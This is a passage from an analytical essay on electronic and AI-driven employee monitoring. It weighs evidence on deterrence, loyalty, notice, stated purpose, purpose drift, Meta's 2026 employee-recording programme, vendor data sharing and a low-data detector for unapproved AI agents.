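G > p × S + L

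As before, G is the gain, p the perceived chance of being noticed and S the sanction. L is how bad the employee would feel about betraying her employer, even if nobody found out. Guilt, pride in the work and affection for colleagues all increase L.

Monitoring raises p, but if employees take it as an insult, it also lowers L. It makes an employee more likely to break the rule when L falls by more than p × S rises. Suppose that selling a client list would bring a clerk 100, that the sanction is 1,000, and that her loyalty is worth 90 before the company installs anything:

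| Situation | p × S | L | Total cost of selling | Does she sell for 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 90 | 110 | No |
| Weak monitoring that she resents | 6% × 1,000 = 60 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| Strong monitoring that she resents | 15% × 1,000 = 150 | 20 | 170 | No |
| Strong monitoring, but she uses a method it can't detect | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| The company removes the monitoring and she still resents it | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 20 | 40 | Yes |

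In the second row, monitoring triples the chance of catching the clerk, but she goes from honest to stealing because the expected sanction rises by 40 while her loyalty falls by 70. Strong monitoring deters any act it can detect, because an expected sanction of 150 is enough without any loyalty. The fourth row shows that software, unlike loyalty, does not deter betrayals that employees expect it to miss.

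The model fits most of the evidence fairly well. Pierce and colleagues counted the thefts that the software was designed to detect, and those fell. The studies in the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues counted misconduct in general, much of which no monitoring could detect, and on average it rose slightly. The hospital units that stopped monitoring resemble the last row. In the call centres, people who thought well of the company may have been loyal enough that changing the rate of checks made no difference to them. Falk and Kosfeld's players resented both small and large minimums, but only a large one took enough from the selfish players to make up for the effect of that resentment.

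Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on how many people it restrains and how many it alienates. Suppose nine of the 900 people at Ines's company have no loyalty and would sell client data by email. Strong email monitoring stops all nine from emailing it. But it also offends 20 loyal clerks, any of whom could photograph a screen with a private phone, which the software can't see. If a photograph is worth as much as the file, the nine switch to photographs and the 20 join them, leaving the company with 29 potential thieves instead of nine.

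Thieves may not switch so easily, though, because a photograph of one screen is worth much less than a complete client list. If a photograph brought in only 30, the nine thieves would still take one, since it costs each of them 20, but the 20 offended clerks would not, since it costs each of them 40. The monitoring would then have worked, because the company would have the same nine thieves doing much less damage.

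Evidence is mixed on whether stopping one kind of misconduct leads people to take up another. Pierce and colleagues cite research on corruption, by Olken among others, that found it does. They also cite Duflo and colleagues, who monitored teachers' attendance and found no such switching.

None of these studies quantified loyalty, so the loyalty term could be used to explain away any result. A fair test would measure loyalty before monitoring starts and count both the misconduct the software can detect and the misconduct it can't. If the model is right, undetectable misconduct should rise where loyalty falls, even as detectable misconduct drops.

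### Trust and the culture of the workplace

Neither meta-analysis measured trust, which critics often say monitoring destroys, so the nearest evidence concerns related attitudes. In the earlier version of their analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring was most clearly linked to the sense that it invades privacy. Its correlation with commitment to the organisation was −0.10, but the confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.18. Its correlation with the feeling that the employer supports its staff was positive (0.22), but this was based on three samples and had an even wider interval. These figures are compatible with either serious damage or none.

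The results are clearer when studies compare milder with more invasive monitoring. Ravid and colleagues counted monitoring as more invasive when it covered more activities, singled out individuals or gave employees less control over it. More invasive monitoring was associated with a lower sense of fairness (−0.16) and autonomy (−0.22) and with worse performance (−0.22), although the performance result comes from only six samples. Screenshots of Ines's home office would count as more invasive than a log of the client files she opens, so an employer who worries about trust has some reason to prefer the log.

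Distrust might make employees less helpful in small ways, such as declining to cover for a colleague. Siegel and colleagues suggest that this loss of help may cancel out the gains from monitoring. Ravid and colleagues' figures give little support to that idea, because the correlation between monitoring and helpful acts outside a person's formal duties was −0.01 across nine samples. Employees did appear to help less under more invasive monitoring, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

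Workplace culture includes shared expectations, such as whether people admit mistakes early or hide them, and a survey of individual satisfaction won't capture these. Ravid and colleagues say researchers have not examined how monitoring affects work climate and culture. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the hand-washing researchers as saying that individual monitoring "is not a panacea" and has to fit the norms, culture and leadership around it. That is a sensible reading of a programme whose effect faded, but they studied how well the system worked without measuring its effect on the hospitals' culture.

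Monitoring burdens managers too. Siegel and colleagues describe research in which supervisors complained that they had lost autonomy because they had to meet targets even when doing so had bad side effects. A supervisor who knows that an elderly client needed a long call may still have to mark the employee down for its length. Researchers have mostly ignored this problem because they usually question only the lowest-ranking workers.

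### How little of the evidence concerns AI

Almost none of this research deals with software that interprets what people write. Half the studies in the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues date from 2009 or earlier, and the researchers last updated their search in April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Most of the studies took place in call centres or laboratories. Ravid and colleagues found few studies of monitoring aimed at people's thoughts, feelings or physical state, which they describe as among the most invasive forms of monitoring.

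The field studies don't closely match AI-driven monitoring either, because in each one the employer was looking for a single well-defined act. The restaurant software used an algorithm to flag named employees, much as an AI system does, but it searched for patterns in till records and did not analyse what servers said to each other. The call centres checked reported pledges, the airline used fuel data and the hospitals tracked the use of dispensers. Siegel and colleagues excluded hand-washing studies from their meta-analysis because ordinary work, unlike hand-washing, has many parts.

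AI that classifies content would probably change both how well monitoring deters misconduct and how much it damages employees' loyalty. A model that reads chat messages can catch misconduct that older software would miss. It also reads personal messages, such as one about a colleague's divorce, and employees are likely to resent that more than a check on till records. If staff don't know what the model looks for, they may overestimate its reach and avoid even misconduct it couldn't detect, or they may decide its flags are arbitrary and stop paying attention to them.

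The restaurant chains offer a practical way to find out which effect is larger. A company that installs such a system one office at a time could compare the offices that have it with those that don't yet. It would have to count losses from every source, including those the model can't detect, and ask staff about their loyalty before they hear about the software.

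## Whether telling employees, or giving a kinder purpose, changes their response

An employer that monitors its staff also has to decide what to tell them. Ines's company could install its software without telling staff, announce it in one line, or explain exactly what it records. It could also describe the same screenshots as protection against theft or as a way to help clerks improve. People who recommend openness and a kind purpose often treat three separate claims as one: that notice improves employees' attitudes, that a benign purpose improves their attitudes, and that either one improves their conduct. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, mixed for the second, and thin for the third.

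### Notice and attitudes

In the earlier version of their meta-analysis, Ravid and colleagues pooled studies that compared more open with less open monitoring, on a scale from telling employees nothing to telling them everything, including the purpose. More open monitoring had a correlation of 0.24 with better attitudes to work (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.39) across 13 samples and 3,559 people. The correlation was 0.22 with a sense of fairness and 0.38 with job satisfaction, though the satisfaction figure comes from only four samples.

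By comparison, Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between monitoring and job satisfaction in their 2022 meta-analysis. How openly an employer monitors may therefore affect employees' attitudes at least as much as whether it monitors. But some of the link between openness and attitudes could run the other way, since employees who already like their employer may be more likely to describe it as open.

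Openness was much more weakly related to the feeling that monitoring invades privacy (correlation −0.08, interval −0.20 to 0.03). Nissenbaum's account of privacy would predict this, because telling Ines about the screenshots does not change who receives them.

Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes, but they based this on comparisons of its purpose, its target, and whether it was continuous. They could not pool results on openness because only two studies had compared more open with less open monitoring and also measured stress. There is no good evidence that notice reduces stress, but researchers have hardly looked.

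An honest notice about AI monitoring also has to mention the AI, and people may not like learning about it. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 157 students to brainstorm theme park ideas during a video call. They told some that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and others that an AI would. After three minutes, every group heard that it was not producing enough ideas. The "AI" was only an account named "AI Technology Feed", so the students were reacting to what they believed about the monitoring.

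Students who thought an AI was monitoring them produced an average of 6.07 ideas each, compared with 8.37 for those with a human monitor. When invited to comment on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group. The human monitor had spoken the message aloud while the AI sent it in writing, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and made the two versions match. The gap narrowed but remained, at 6.18 ideas against 7.74.

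Everyone in these experiments knew about the monitoring. Employees will probably respond less favorably to an employer that says it uses AI than to one that says a supervisor checks the work. That gives employers a motive to write vague notices, and it casts doubt on whether the benefits of openness found in older studies carry over fully to AI.

### The same monitoring with a different purpose

Schlund and Zitek also tested purpose. They asked 814 people to imagine working as telephone sales representatives whose employer would analyse a sample of their completed calls. The researchers varied whether an algorithm or a person did the analysis, and whether the purpose was to evaluate performance (controlling) or to give feedback that would help the employee develop (developmental). Participants rated how much autonomy they would feel and how strongly they would intend to quit, on scales from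 1 to 7.

| Who analyses the calls, and why | Perceived autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to evaluate | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Person, to evaluate | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Algorithm, to give feedback | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, to give feedback | 3.03 | 4.55 |

Using the algorithm to give people feedback instead of evaluating them lowered their intention to quit by 0.86 points, or about half a standard deviation. That is roughly three times the difference between being evaluated by the algorithm and being evaluated by a person, and that smaller difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the purpose was feedback, people no longer reacted worse to the algorithm than to a person.

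The average intention to quit was still above the midpoint of the scale in all four groups. Schlund and Zitek had no group without monitoring, so some of this may reflect what people think of telephone sales. The two purposes also differed in more than wording, since an evaluation can cost someone a bonus and feedback normally can't. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer monitoring with milder consequences, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond if an employer changed only the description.

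The purpose may also explain why earlier experiments had the opposite result. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when technology did it without any human involvement, because they worried less about being judged. Schlund and Zitek describe those experiments as set in more developmental contexts. Ines may well prefer software to a supervisor if nobody will judge her on the result, but if it decides her pay, she may want someone who can understand why a call took so long.

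In *The impact of the perceived purpose of electronic performance monitoring*, Wells, Moorman and Werner (2007) studied, outside the laboratory, how the purpose employees saw in their employer's monitoring related to fairness, job satisfaction, commitment and a felt obligation to give something back. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that people are more satisfied, and feel more fairly treated, when they see monitoring as developmental. But the study measured the purpose employees perceived, and employees who were already content may have credited the company with kinder motives.

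Stating a reason for monitoring doesn't always help. In a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, summarised by the business ethics organisation Ethical Systems, people judged companies described as having different amounts of monitoring. When the monitoring was heavy, adding the most common justifications made no difference to how ethical people thought the company was.

In their meta-analysis, Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by the purpose that researchers had given participants for the monitoring. The figures below are correlations from comparing monitored with unmonitored people, with 95% confidence intervals.

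| Purpose | Attitudes to work | Stress | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance appraisal, loss prevention or profit | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.17) |
| Development | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.61) | No studies | Too few studies |
| Administration or safety | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| No stated purpose | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

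Employees' attitudes appear most favorable under developmental monitoring, but that estimate comes from three samples and does not rule out a negative effect. None of the studies of developmental monitoring had measured stress, so the claim that a kind purpose makes monitoring less stressful was almost untested in 2020.

### A study of 29 German companies

Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, tested that claim by surveying blue-collar workers at 29 industrial companies in south-west Germany. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. From a list of 15 monitoring techniques, such as recording how fast they worked, workers reported 5.7 on average. They also rated their stress, job satisfaction and engagement on scales from 1 to 5.

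The researchers asked about four things that might weaken or strengthen the effect of monitoring: how far workers saw its purpose as developmental, how far they saw it as controlling, whether their supervisor invited their opinions (participative leadership), and how much influence their works council had over data protection.

Workers' stress was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional monitoring technique that workers at their company reported on average (95% credible interval 0.03 to 0.18, the range that probably contains the true value). Monitoring had no clear link with satisfaction or engagement.

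None of the four factors reliably changed the link between the number of monitoring techniques and stress. The table shows how a one-point rise in each factor changed the stress associated with each extra technique, first between companies and then between colleagues in the same company.

| Factor | Between companies | Between colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental purpose | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.24) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) |
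| Controlling purpose | −0.04 (−0.24 to 0.16) | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.05) |
| Participative leadership | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.14) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Works-council influence | 0.04 (−0.24 to 0.30) | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.04) |

The clearest result about purpose was unexpected. In companies where workers saw monitoring as more developmental, extra monitoring went with lower satisfaction and engagement, perhaps because staff who expected help felt let down. But the researchers tested 24 combinations of factor, outcome and level, so one or two might well look convincing by chance. Siegel, König and Jörg found no compelling evidence that either purpose changes the effects of monitoring.

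This need not contradict Schlund and Zitek. Everyone in their experiment imagined the same monitoring, and a kinder purpose made it more acceptable. The German researchers tested whether purpose changes how much worse workers fare as monitoring increases. Purpose did matter on its own in the German data, where workers who saw monitoring as controlling were more stressed (a correlation of 0.40) and less satisfied (−0.36).

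One of the questions on controlling purpose helps explain that strong correlation. It asked whether data collection "leads to increased pressure regarding performance and time". People who feel pressure at work tend to report stress too, whatever their employer has said about its motives. The scale seems to measure how monitoring feels more than the purpose a company announces, so the study is weak evidence on whether a better announcement would help.

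### How much the German study could detect

The article reports 365 workers in its abstract but 391 in its description of the method. An earlier version of the study, in Siegel (2022), *Electronic Monitoring of Employees*, explains the difference. The researchers collected 391 questionnaires, but the earlier version excluded 19 people who had left more than 20% of the answers blank and seven who had skipped more than two of the monitoring questions, leaving 365. The article includes all 391 because its method can use incomplete answers, and the abstract seems to have kept the old number.

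The correct sample size for the published results is therefore 391. Keeping everyone departs from the registered plan to exclude people who left many blanks, a departure acknowledged in the article. Siegel had already run the earlier analysis on all 391 and found no substantial difference.

The two versions differ on some results. In the dissertation, participative leadership clearly weakened the link between monitoring and lower satisfaction among colleagues, and workers who reported more monitoring than their colleagues were clearly more stressed. In the article, the intervals for both effects include zero. Both versions use data from the same workers, so the differences must come from the analysis. Effects that appear or vanish depending on the analysis are not a firm basis for advice to employers.

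Although the sample is 391, the comparison between companies rests on only 29 of them. If a one-point rise in developmental purpose completely removed the link with stress, its figure in the table would be about −0.10. The interval runs from −0.16 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with such a rise removing the link completely or more than tripling it.

By a rough calculation, the study would have to be much larger. Its interval extends about 0.20 on either side of the estimate, and that margin would have to shrink to 0.10 to distinguish a purpose that eliminates the link from one that has no effect. The margin falls with the square root of the number of companies, so halving it takes four times as many, or 116. Detecting a purpose that halves the link would take about 464. Even at those sizes, the study would have only an even chance of finding the effect.

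The test of works councils was weaker still, because some companies had none, and in the dissertation it covered 17 companies and 173 workers. Companies with a council used about as many monitoring techniques (5.82) as companies without one (5.59). The article also reports the effect of council influence on the number of techniques as 1.05 and describes it as an increase. Given the statistical model, this appears to be a ratio, meaning 5% more techniques for each extra point of influence. The interval runs from 16% fewer to 33% more, so there is no detectable effect.

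Workers with a council saw monitoring as more controlling than workers without one (2.61 versus 2.06). Siegel, König and Jörg suggest that councils may give staff a more realistic picture than management does. If so, a good council could make monitoring fairer without making workers feel better about it. The case for collective agreement doesn't depend on lower stress, since people can resent a rule they had a fair say in making.

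Siegel, König and Jörg offer two explanations for finding so little effect. German law already restricts monitoring, so the stated purpose may matter less there than in countries with weaker protection. They also suspect that earlier findings on purpose and participation partly reflect selective reporting, because such results often fail to replicate. Both explanations are plausible, and their study is too small to show which is right. It doesn't support the expectation that a better explanation will remove the stress, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless either.

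### Who sees the data and who controls it

In *Who's watching you?*, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025) gave 886 employees descriptions of software that monitored their work. The descriptions varied in whether only the employee or also their manager could see the data, how much work the software saved, how well the manager and employee got on, the manager's leadership style, and whether the works council offered support.

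When managers could see the data, people felt the software invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about evaluation and accepted the software less. Good relations with the manager and support from a works council didn't soften these reactions, even when the software saved work. Wolff and colleagues varied managers' access together with how the data would be used, so their study can't show which of the two bothered people more.

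People who strongly believed in data transparency at companies reacted less badly to managers' access. The researchers measured a belief participants already held, which a company can't create by sending out a notice, so the result doesn't prove that openness helps. It suggests that the same announcement will reassure some employees and do little for others.

People's responses also depend on what the software records. Wolff and Niessen (2023), in *Everything under Control?*, found that people reported more invasion of privacy, and more reactance (an urge to resist a loss of freedom), when software took screenshots or read faces than when it only measured screen time. Notice can't explain this difference, because the participants knew what each kind of software did.

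Ravid and colleagues likewise found that people with more say over how or when they were monitored had better attitudes (0.24), a stronger sense of fairness (0.26), and a weaker sense that monitoring invaded their privacy (−0.15). This kind of participation is more direct than anything in the German study, which asked whether supervisors welcomed ideas in general. A supervisor can do that without giving employees any control over monitoring.

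These results favour changing the system over changing how it is described. If Ines's company wants clerks to mind its software less, letting only a small security team see the records will probably help more than sending a warmer email about them. Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, though, and people can misjudge how they would react to software they used every day.

### From attitudes to conduct

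Better attitudes would matter more to employers if they led to better behaviour. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 between openness about monitoring and performance, broadly defined, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25. They reported no result on openness and misconduct. Monitoring deters employees only if they know about it. Theft fell when restaurants studied by Pierce and colleagues told servers about theft-detection software. Fear of discovery could explain the entire drop, even if no one's attitude improved.

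Siegel's dissertation includes a survey of 250 employees, recruited through personal contacts and social media, who reported their own counterproductive work behaviour. Overall, monitoring had almost no correlation with misconduct (−0.02). To separate fear from resentment, the survey also measured whether employees thought the company would notice misconduct and whether they felt it had broken its unwritten promises to them. These two factors could push in opposite directions.

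Employees who reported more monitoring were somewhat more likely to think the company would notice misconduct (0.13), and people who thought so misbehaved a little less (−0.11). Monitoring also had a weak and uncertain link with a sense of broken promises (0.06), and people who felt let down misbehaved more (0.21). Multiplying the two estimates along each path gives about −0.014 for fear and 0.013 for resentment, so the two nearly cancel out. The deterrence model with a loyalty term would predict this if monitoring raised the perceived chance of being noticed and lowered loyalty by similar amounts. But the estimates are imprecise, and people may not admit to misconduct in a survey.

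A kinder purpose should help by reducing resentment, and the data are consistent with this but inconclusive. Among the 161 people who could rate the purpose of their employer's monitoring, misconduct correlated at −0.11 with a developmental purpose and 0.11 with a controlling one, and both intervals include zero. A controlling purpose correlated much more clearly with a sense of broken promises (0.37).

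Two other surveys linked the perceived purpose of monitoring to how people approach their work. Guglielmo's 2024 doctoral dissertation on full-time remote workers in the United States found that monitoring was associated with lower motivation, satisfaction and engagement. Those relationships turned positive when employees thought the monitoring served their own development, and more engaged employees reported less misconduct. In *Big Brother or big bother?*, DelVecchio, Deeter-Schmelz and Anselmi (2013) found that salespeople who thought their managers monitored them to provide information were more focused on customers, though less so in very bureaucratic companies.

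These studies can't show that changing the stated purpose of monitoring would change behaviour, because none of them both varied the purpose and measured what people did. Schlund and Zitek varied the purpose, but measured only what people said they would do in an imagined job. Their theme-park experiments measured real work, but gave everyone the same purpose. An experiment that changes only the purpose of monitoring and then counts misconduct would fill the gap.

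### "A deterrent" is a controlling purpose

Employers who call monitoring a deterrent sometimes cite research on developmental monitoring, but that research concerns a different purpose. Siegel, König and Jörg define a controlling purpose as one that includes "preventing loafing, theft, and other undesired behavior", which covers deterrence. A developmental purpose serves the employee's own interests, and stopping an employee from stealing a client list doesn't serve that employee's interests.

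Monitoring used as a deterrent therefore belongs in the top row of Ravid and colleagues' table, with performance appraisal and loss prevention, which is associated with worse attitudes (−0.20) and more stress (0.15). The milder results for monitoring used for development don't apply to it, however gently the company words its announcement.

Mistakes are an exception. When Ines tries to send a client file to her personal email, the software could warn her before the message leaves. The warning would help her and only she would see it, which is the arrangement that Wolff and colleagues' participants preferred. A company could honestly call that warning developmental, but not a running risk score that a security analyst reads.

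No published study appears to have directly compared monitoring described as "a deterrent" with monitoring described as "a punishment." Ravid and colleagues couldn't compare the two because their top category combines discouraging misconduct with holding people to account through rewards and punishments. It isn't known whether employees notice the distinction.

The deterrence model suggests that kinder wording could backfire. Strong monitoring deters even the clerk who resents it, because she would gain 100 by selling the client list but lose 170 (an expected sanction of 15% × 1,000 = 150, plus 20 for loyalty). If the company then tells her that the software is "a deterrent, not a punishment", and she believes it, her loyalty recovers to 50. But she now expects only a warning if she is caught, which would be as bad as losing 300. Her expected loss from selling falls to 95 (15% × 300 = 45,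 plus 50 for loyalty), so she sells the list.

The kinder message has improved her attitude but worsened her conduct. If she had understood it to mean only that the company would rather prevent theft than dismiss thieves, she would still have expected a sanction of 1,000. Selling would then have cost her 200, and the message would have helped both her attitude and her conduct. The effect depends on how employees interpret the message, so an experiment would need to measure their interpretation.

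Such an experiment would be simple to design. A company would install the same software for everyone, with the same consequences for misconduct, but tell one group that the software is meant to deter misconduct and another that it is meant to catch and punish it. Researchers would ask both groups how likely they thought misconduct was to be discovered and what they expected to happen if it was, then compare the groups' attitudes and behaviour.

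Ines's company, with 900 employees, is large enough to test whether the wording changes how staff feel, but too small to test whether it prevents theft. Detecting a shift in attitudes of a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half the effect Schlund and Zitek found for the algorithm, would take about 400 people in each group. Detecting a fall in theft from 1% of staff to 0.5% would take about 4,700 in each.

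## Whether employees can rely on the purpose they were told

Employees have to take most of an employer's stated purpose on trust, however it is worded. When Ines's company announces that it takes screenshots to find leaks, she can confirm the screenshots by examining her laptop. But the stated purpose is also a promise about what the company will do with the images later, which she has no way to check.

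Notice loses much of its value without that promise. It is supposed to let employees judge how monitoring affects them, and a screenshot that can only be used to find a leak matters much less to Ines than one that may also help decide who is laid off, even though the same description of the software would be accurate in both cases.

Deterrence also depends on staff believing the promise. If they stop trusting that "a deterrent, not a punishment" means the company will ignore slow afternoons, they may lose the loyalty that prevents thefts the software can't detect.

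### How a purpose drifts

Purpose drift is the use of monitoring data for something other than the purpose the employer gave its staff. It can happen without anyone having lied. Suppose Ines's company keeps a year of screenshots so that it can investigate leaks. In October the claims department falls behind, and its head wants to know who is working slowly. The company already has the screenshots and doesn't need to buy or install anything. Nothing technical stops an analyst from giving the model a new description, such as "screens showing no claims work", and running it over the archive. By the afternoon the department head has a ranked list of clerks, and may sincerely think it fairer than a supervisor's impressions.

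The deterrence model applies to employers as well as employees. Breaking the promise pays when

B > q × C

where B is the value of the second use, q is the chance that staff find out, and C is what discovery would cost the company in resignations, lawsuits and goodwill. Suppose the ranked list is worth 50,000 to the company and discovery would cost it 400,000. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected cost is 20,000 and the second use pays. It stops paying once the chance rises above 12.5%. Ines can't see who has searched her records, and a manager can act on the list without mentioning it, so the chance is normally low.

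Many employers would keep their word anyway, just as most clerks wouldn't steal. But Ines can't tell whether hers would, and the managers who made the promise may leave while the company still has the data.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made an explicit promise of this kind in 2026. Its Model Capability Initiative was meant to collect recordings of people using computers so that its AI could learn to do the same. Because Meta wasn't trying to detect or deter theft or misconduct, the case is no evidence on whether monitoring prevents wrongdoing, but it is good evidence on how far staff can rely on an employer's assurances.

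In April, Meta told its US employees that software on their work computers would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. A spokesperson said Meta would use the data only for AI training and not for performance reviews, according to heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. He also promised safeguards for sensitive content, but did not explain what the software would leave out.

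Meta employees could not opt out of the project on their work laptops. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when one employee asked what kind of privacy review the project had been through, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied "the usual kind?" That same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, so staff had reason to worry that their data would be used for other purposes.

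By the end of May, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that they warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure".

Reuters then found that the tool collected more than Meta had first described. *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), Allwork.Space's version of the Reuters story, reports that the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites. The tool also captured emails and direct messages that US staff received from colleagues abroad, whose own computers didn't have it. A lawyer at the European privacy group NOYB objected that people had written those messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them to an AI model was incompatible with that purpose.

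Meta replied that the tool focused on how people use computers, not on what their screens show. That may well describe what Meta wanted from the data, but the tool still captured the messages. Meta also told staff that it would separate the data from their identities, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. This would make the data harder to use in a performance review, but it would also prevent employees from finding out what Meta held on them.

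One employee analysed the tool's log files and concluded that Meta had added it to its existing data-security software. She said this gave the tool access to the web addresses staff visited and anything they copied and pasted, which it stored unencrypted. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss the details. If she was right, software that staff had accepted as protection against leaks was now collecting training data.

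On 2 June, Meta vice president Stephane Kasriel told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. He wrote that Meta remained confident in the privacy protections it had in place at launch, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). heise's *After protests* adds that Meta promised to summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed and said that strict controls let only a few engineers see the raw data.

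Sixteen days later, Meta discovered that data from the programme was open to staff across the company. Kasriel said the company had dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix didn't hold (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*). On 22 June an internal security notice described exposed employee data in 45,000 database tables. According to WIRED, the data included private conversations and "people and performance data". Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5, according to Quartz (2026).

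Meta suspended the programme that day and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. An employee pointed out that thousands of staff had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computers, but nobody has confirmed that the exposed tables contained any of it. Bosworth told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

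The suspension was still in force in mid-September, and by then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta has indicated participation would be optional if the programme returned. Meta has not said whether it used the recordings to train its models.

No public evidence shows that Meta used the recordings in performance reviews, so it may have kept that part of its promise. A lawsuit filed in July alleges that Meta's AI tools scored and ranked employees' keystrokes, emails and browsing to help choose whom to lay off, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. The judge refused to halt the layoffs and has not decided the merits. A win for the plaintiffs would not necessarily show that the data came from the Model Capability Initiative, because companies can collect keystrokes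 in several ways.

The promise about access failed, and this weakened the promise about use. Meta's leadership could decide that performance reviews would ignore the recordings, but while the tables were open, any manager could have read a subordinate's conversations and formed an opinion without citing them. Meta's assurances may have been sincere, but the software it ran did not meet the standards its privacy review had approved. Employees therefore have to ask whether their employer is competent to keep its promises as well as whether it is honest.

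The staff petition had correctly predicted this kind of failure, but it won only pauses and exemptions. The recording stopped after the exposure.

### When the software's maker has the data

Many employers buy their monitoring software from another company, so they don't fully control whether their promises about employees' data are kept. Ines's employer may never sell her data, but the software's maker may still pass some of it on.

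Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*, tested nine widely used products, among them Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2, Deputy and When I Work. The researchers came from Northeastern, Vanderbilt, Columbia and the University of California, Berkeley. They signed up as an employer, set up each service for workers, logged in as an employee, and captured everything the websites and apps sent to outside companies, as Northeastern University explains. The project's website, *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), gives the results:

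| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Sends names, email addresses or company names to outside companies | 9 of 9 products, 121 instances |
| Sends details of online activity, such as IP address and pages visited | 9 of 9 products, to 145 outside domains |
| Names specific recipients in its public policies | 2 of 9 products, and both lists were incomplete |
| Can track a worker's precise location at any time | 3 of 9 products |

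The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. One product contacted 54 outside domains and another only 14, so an employer could reduce the problem by choosing carefully, if it could find out how many domains each product contacts. Managers were affected too, with their accounts producing 76 of the 121 instances and workers' accounts producing 45.

The study is strong evidence that data left the products, but weaker evidence of harm, because the researchers couldn't see what the recipients did with it. Not all 145 domains belong to data brokers, since some recipients, such as the payment company Stripe, provide ordinary business services. The study found that identities and technical details were shared, but it does not show that any product passed on screenshots or keystroke logs. Time Doctor has said it does not share such monitoring data with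 advertising platforms or data brokers, according to techyes' *Bossware employer surveillance* (2026).

Deputy objected that the researchers had confused advertising cookies on its public website with its secure employee application. Nguyen answered that they had followed what a worker would experience, starting with visiting the site and clicking "Log In". The distinction matters for judging the application's security, but much less to a worker who has to pass through the website to reach the application and whose name goes to an advertiser on the way.

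Workers can't do much about this themselves. Meta's staff included engineers who could analyze log files, but a shop assistant who clocks in through a phone app usually can't. Negrón, of the worker-support nonprofit Coworker, told Fortune that the workers with the least power tend to be "testing grounds" for the more intrusive kinds of data collection. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* concludes that policymakers should move beyond notice and consent and ban the sale, sharing, and unlimited retention of worker data. A notice that doesn't name the recipients can't help an employee much, so it is hard to argue against disclosing them. A ban on sharing would need exceptions, since a vendor has to send some data to whoever hosts its service.

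### Collecting less

Employers can limit what they are able to do with the data instead of asking staff to trust them. The most reliable limit is not to collect it. One example is Canale and Soulis's detector for unapproved AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on the user's computer.

The detector looks for these agents by checking, once an hour, information that Windows already holds about which programs are installed or running and which outside services they are connected to. It compares this with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. An employer could instead look for the agents by recording everyone's screen.

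Suppose a clerk has written a short script that sends claims to an AI model. The detector can't identify the script by product name, but it reports a probable agent because the script is connected to a known AI service and has opened a command window. The detector never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files. If it finds a secret key for an AI service, it records that the key exists but not the key itself. Because the detector applies fixed rules rather than an AI model, it is electronic monitoring but not AI-driven monitoring.

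Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one computer with 12 imitation agents and 9 ordinary programs. It detected every agent in most of five runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs. Two simpler rules, which ignored whether the outside service was an AI service, each flagged four of the nine ordinary programs. Canale and Soulis warn that these figures overstate the detector's performance, because they had used some of the same cases to correct it and scanned seconds after each agent started. When they scanned an intermittent agent 40 times at random moments, the detector found it 15 times. It missed an agent that ran for only five seconds.

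Collecting less data limits what an employer can learn. With the detector, Ines's company could find out that a clerk uses an unapproved AI tool, but not whether she pasted a client's medical history into it. That is enough for a company that wants to steer staff towards approved tools. A company worried about leaks would need more, such as a check on client files leaving its systems, but it still wouldn't need to see her screen.

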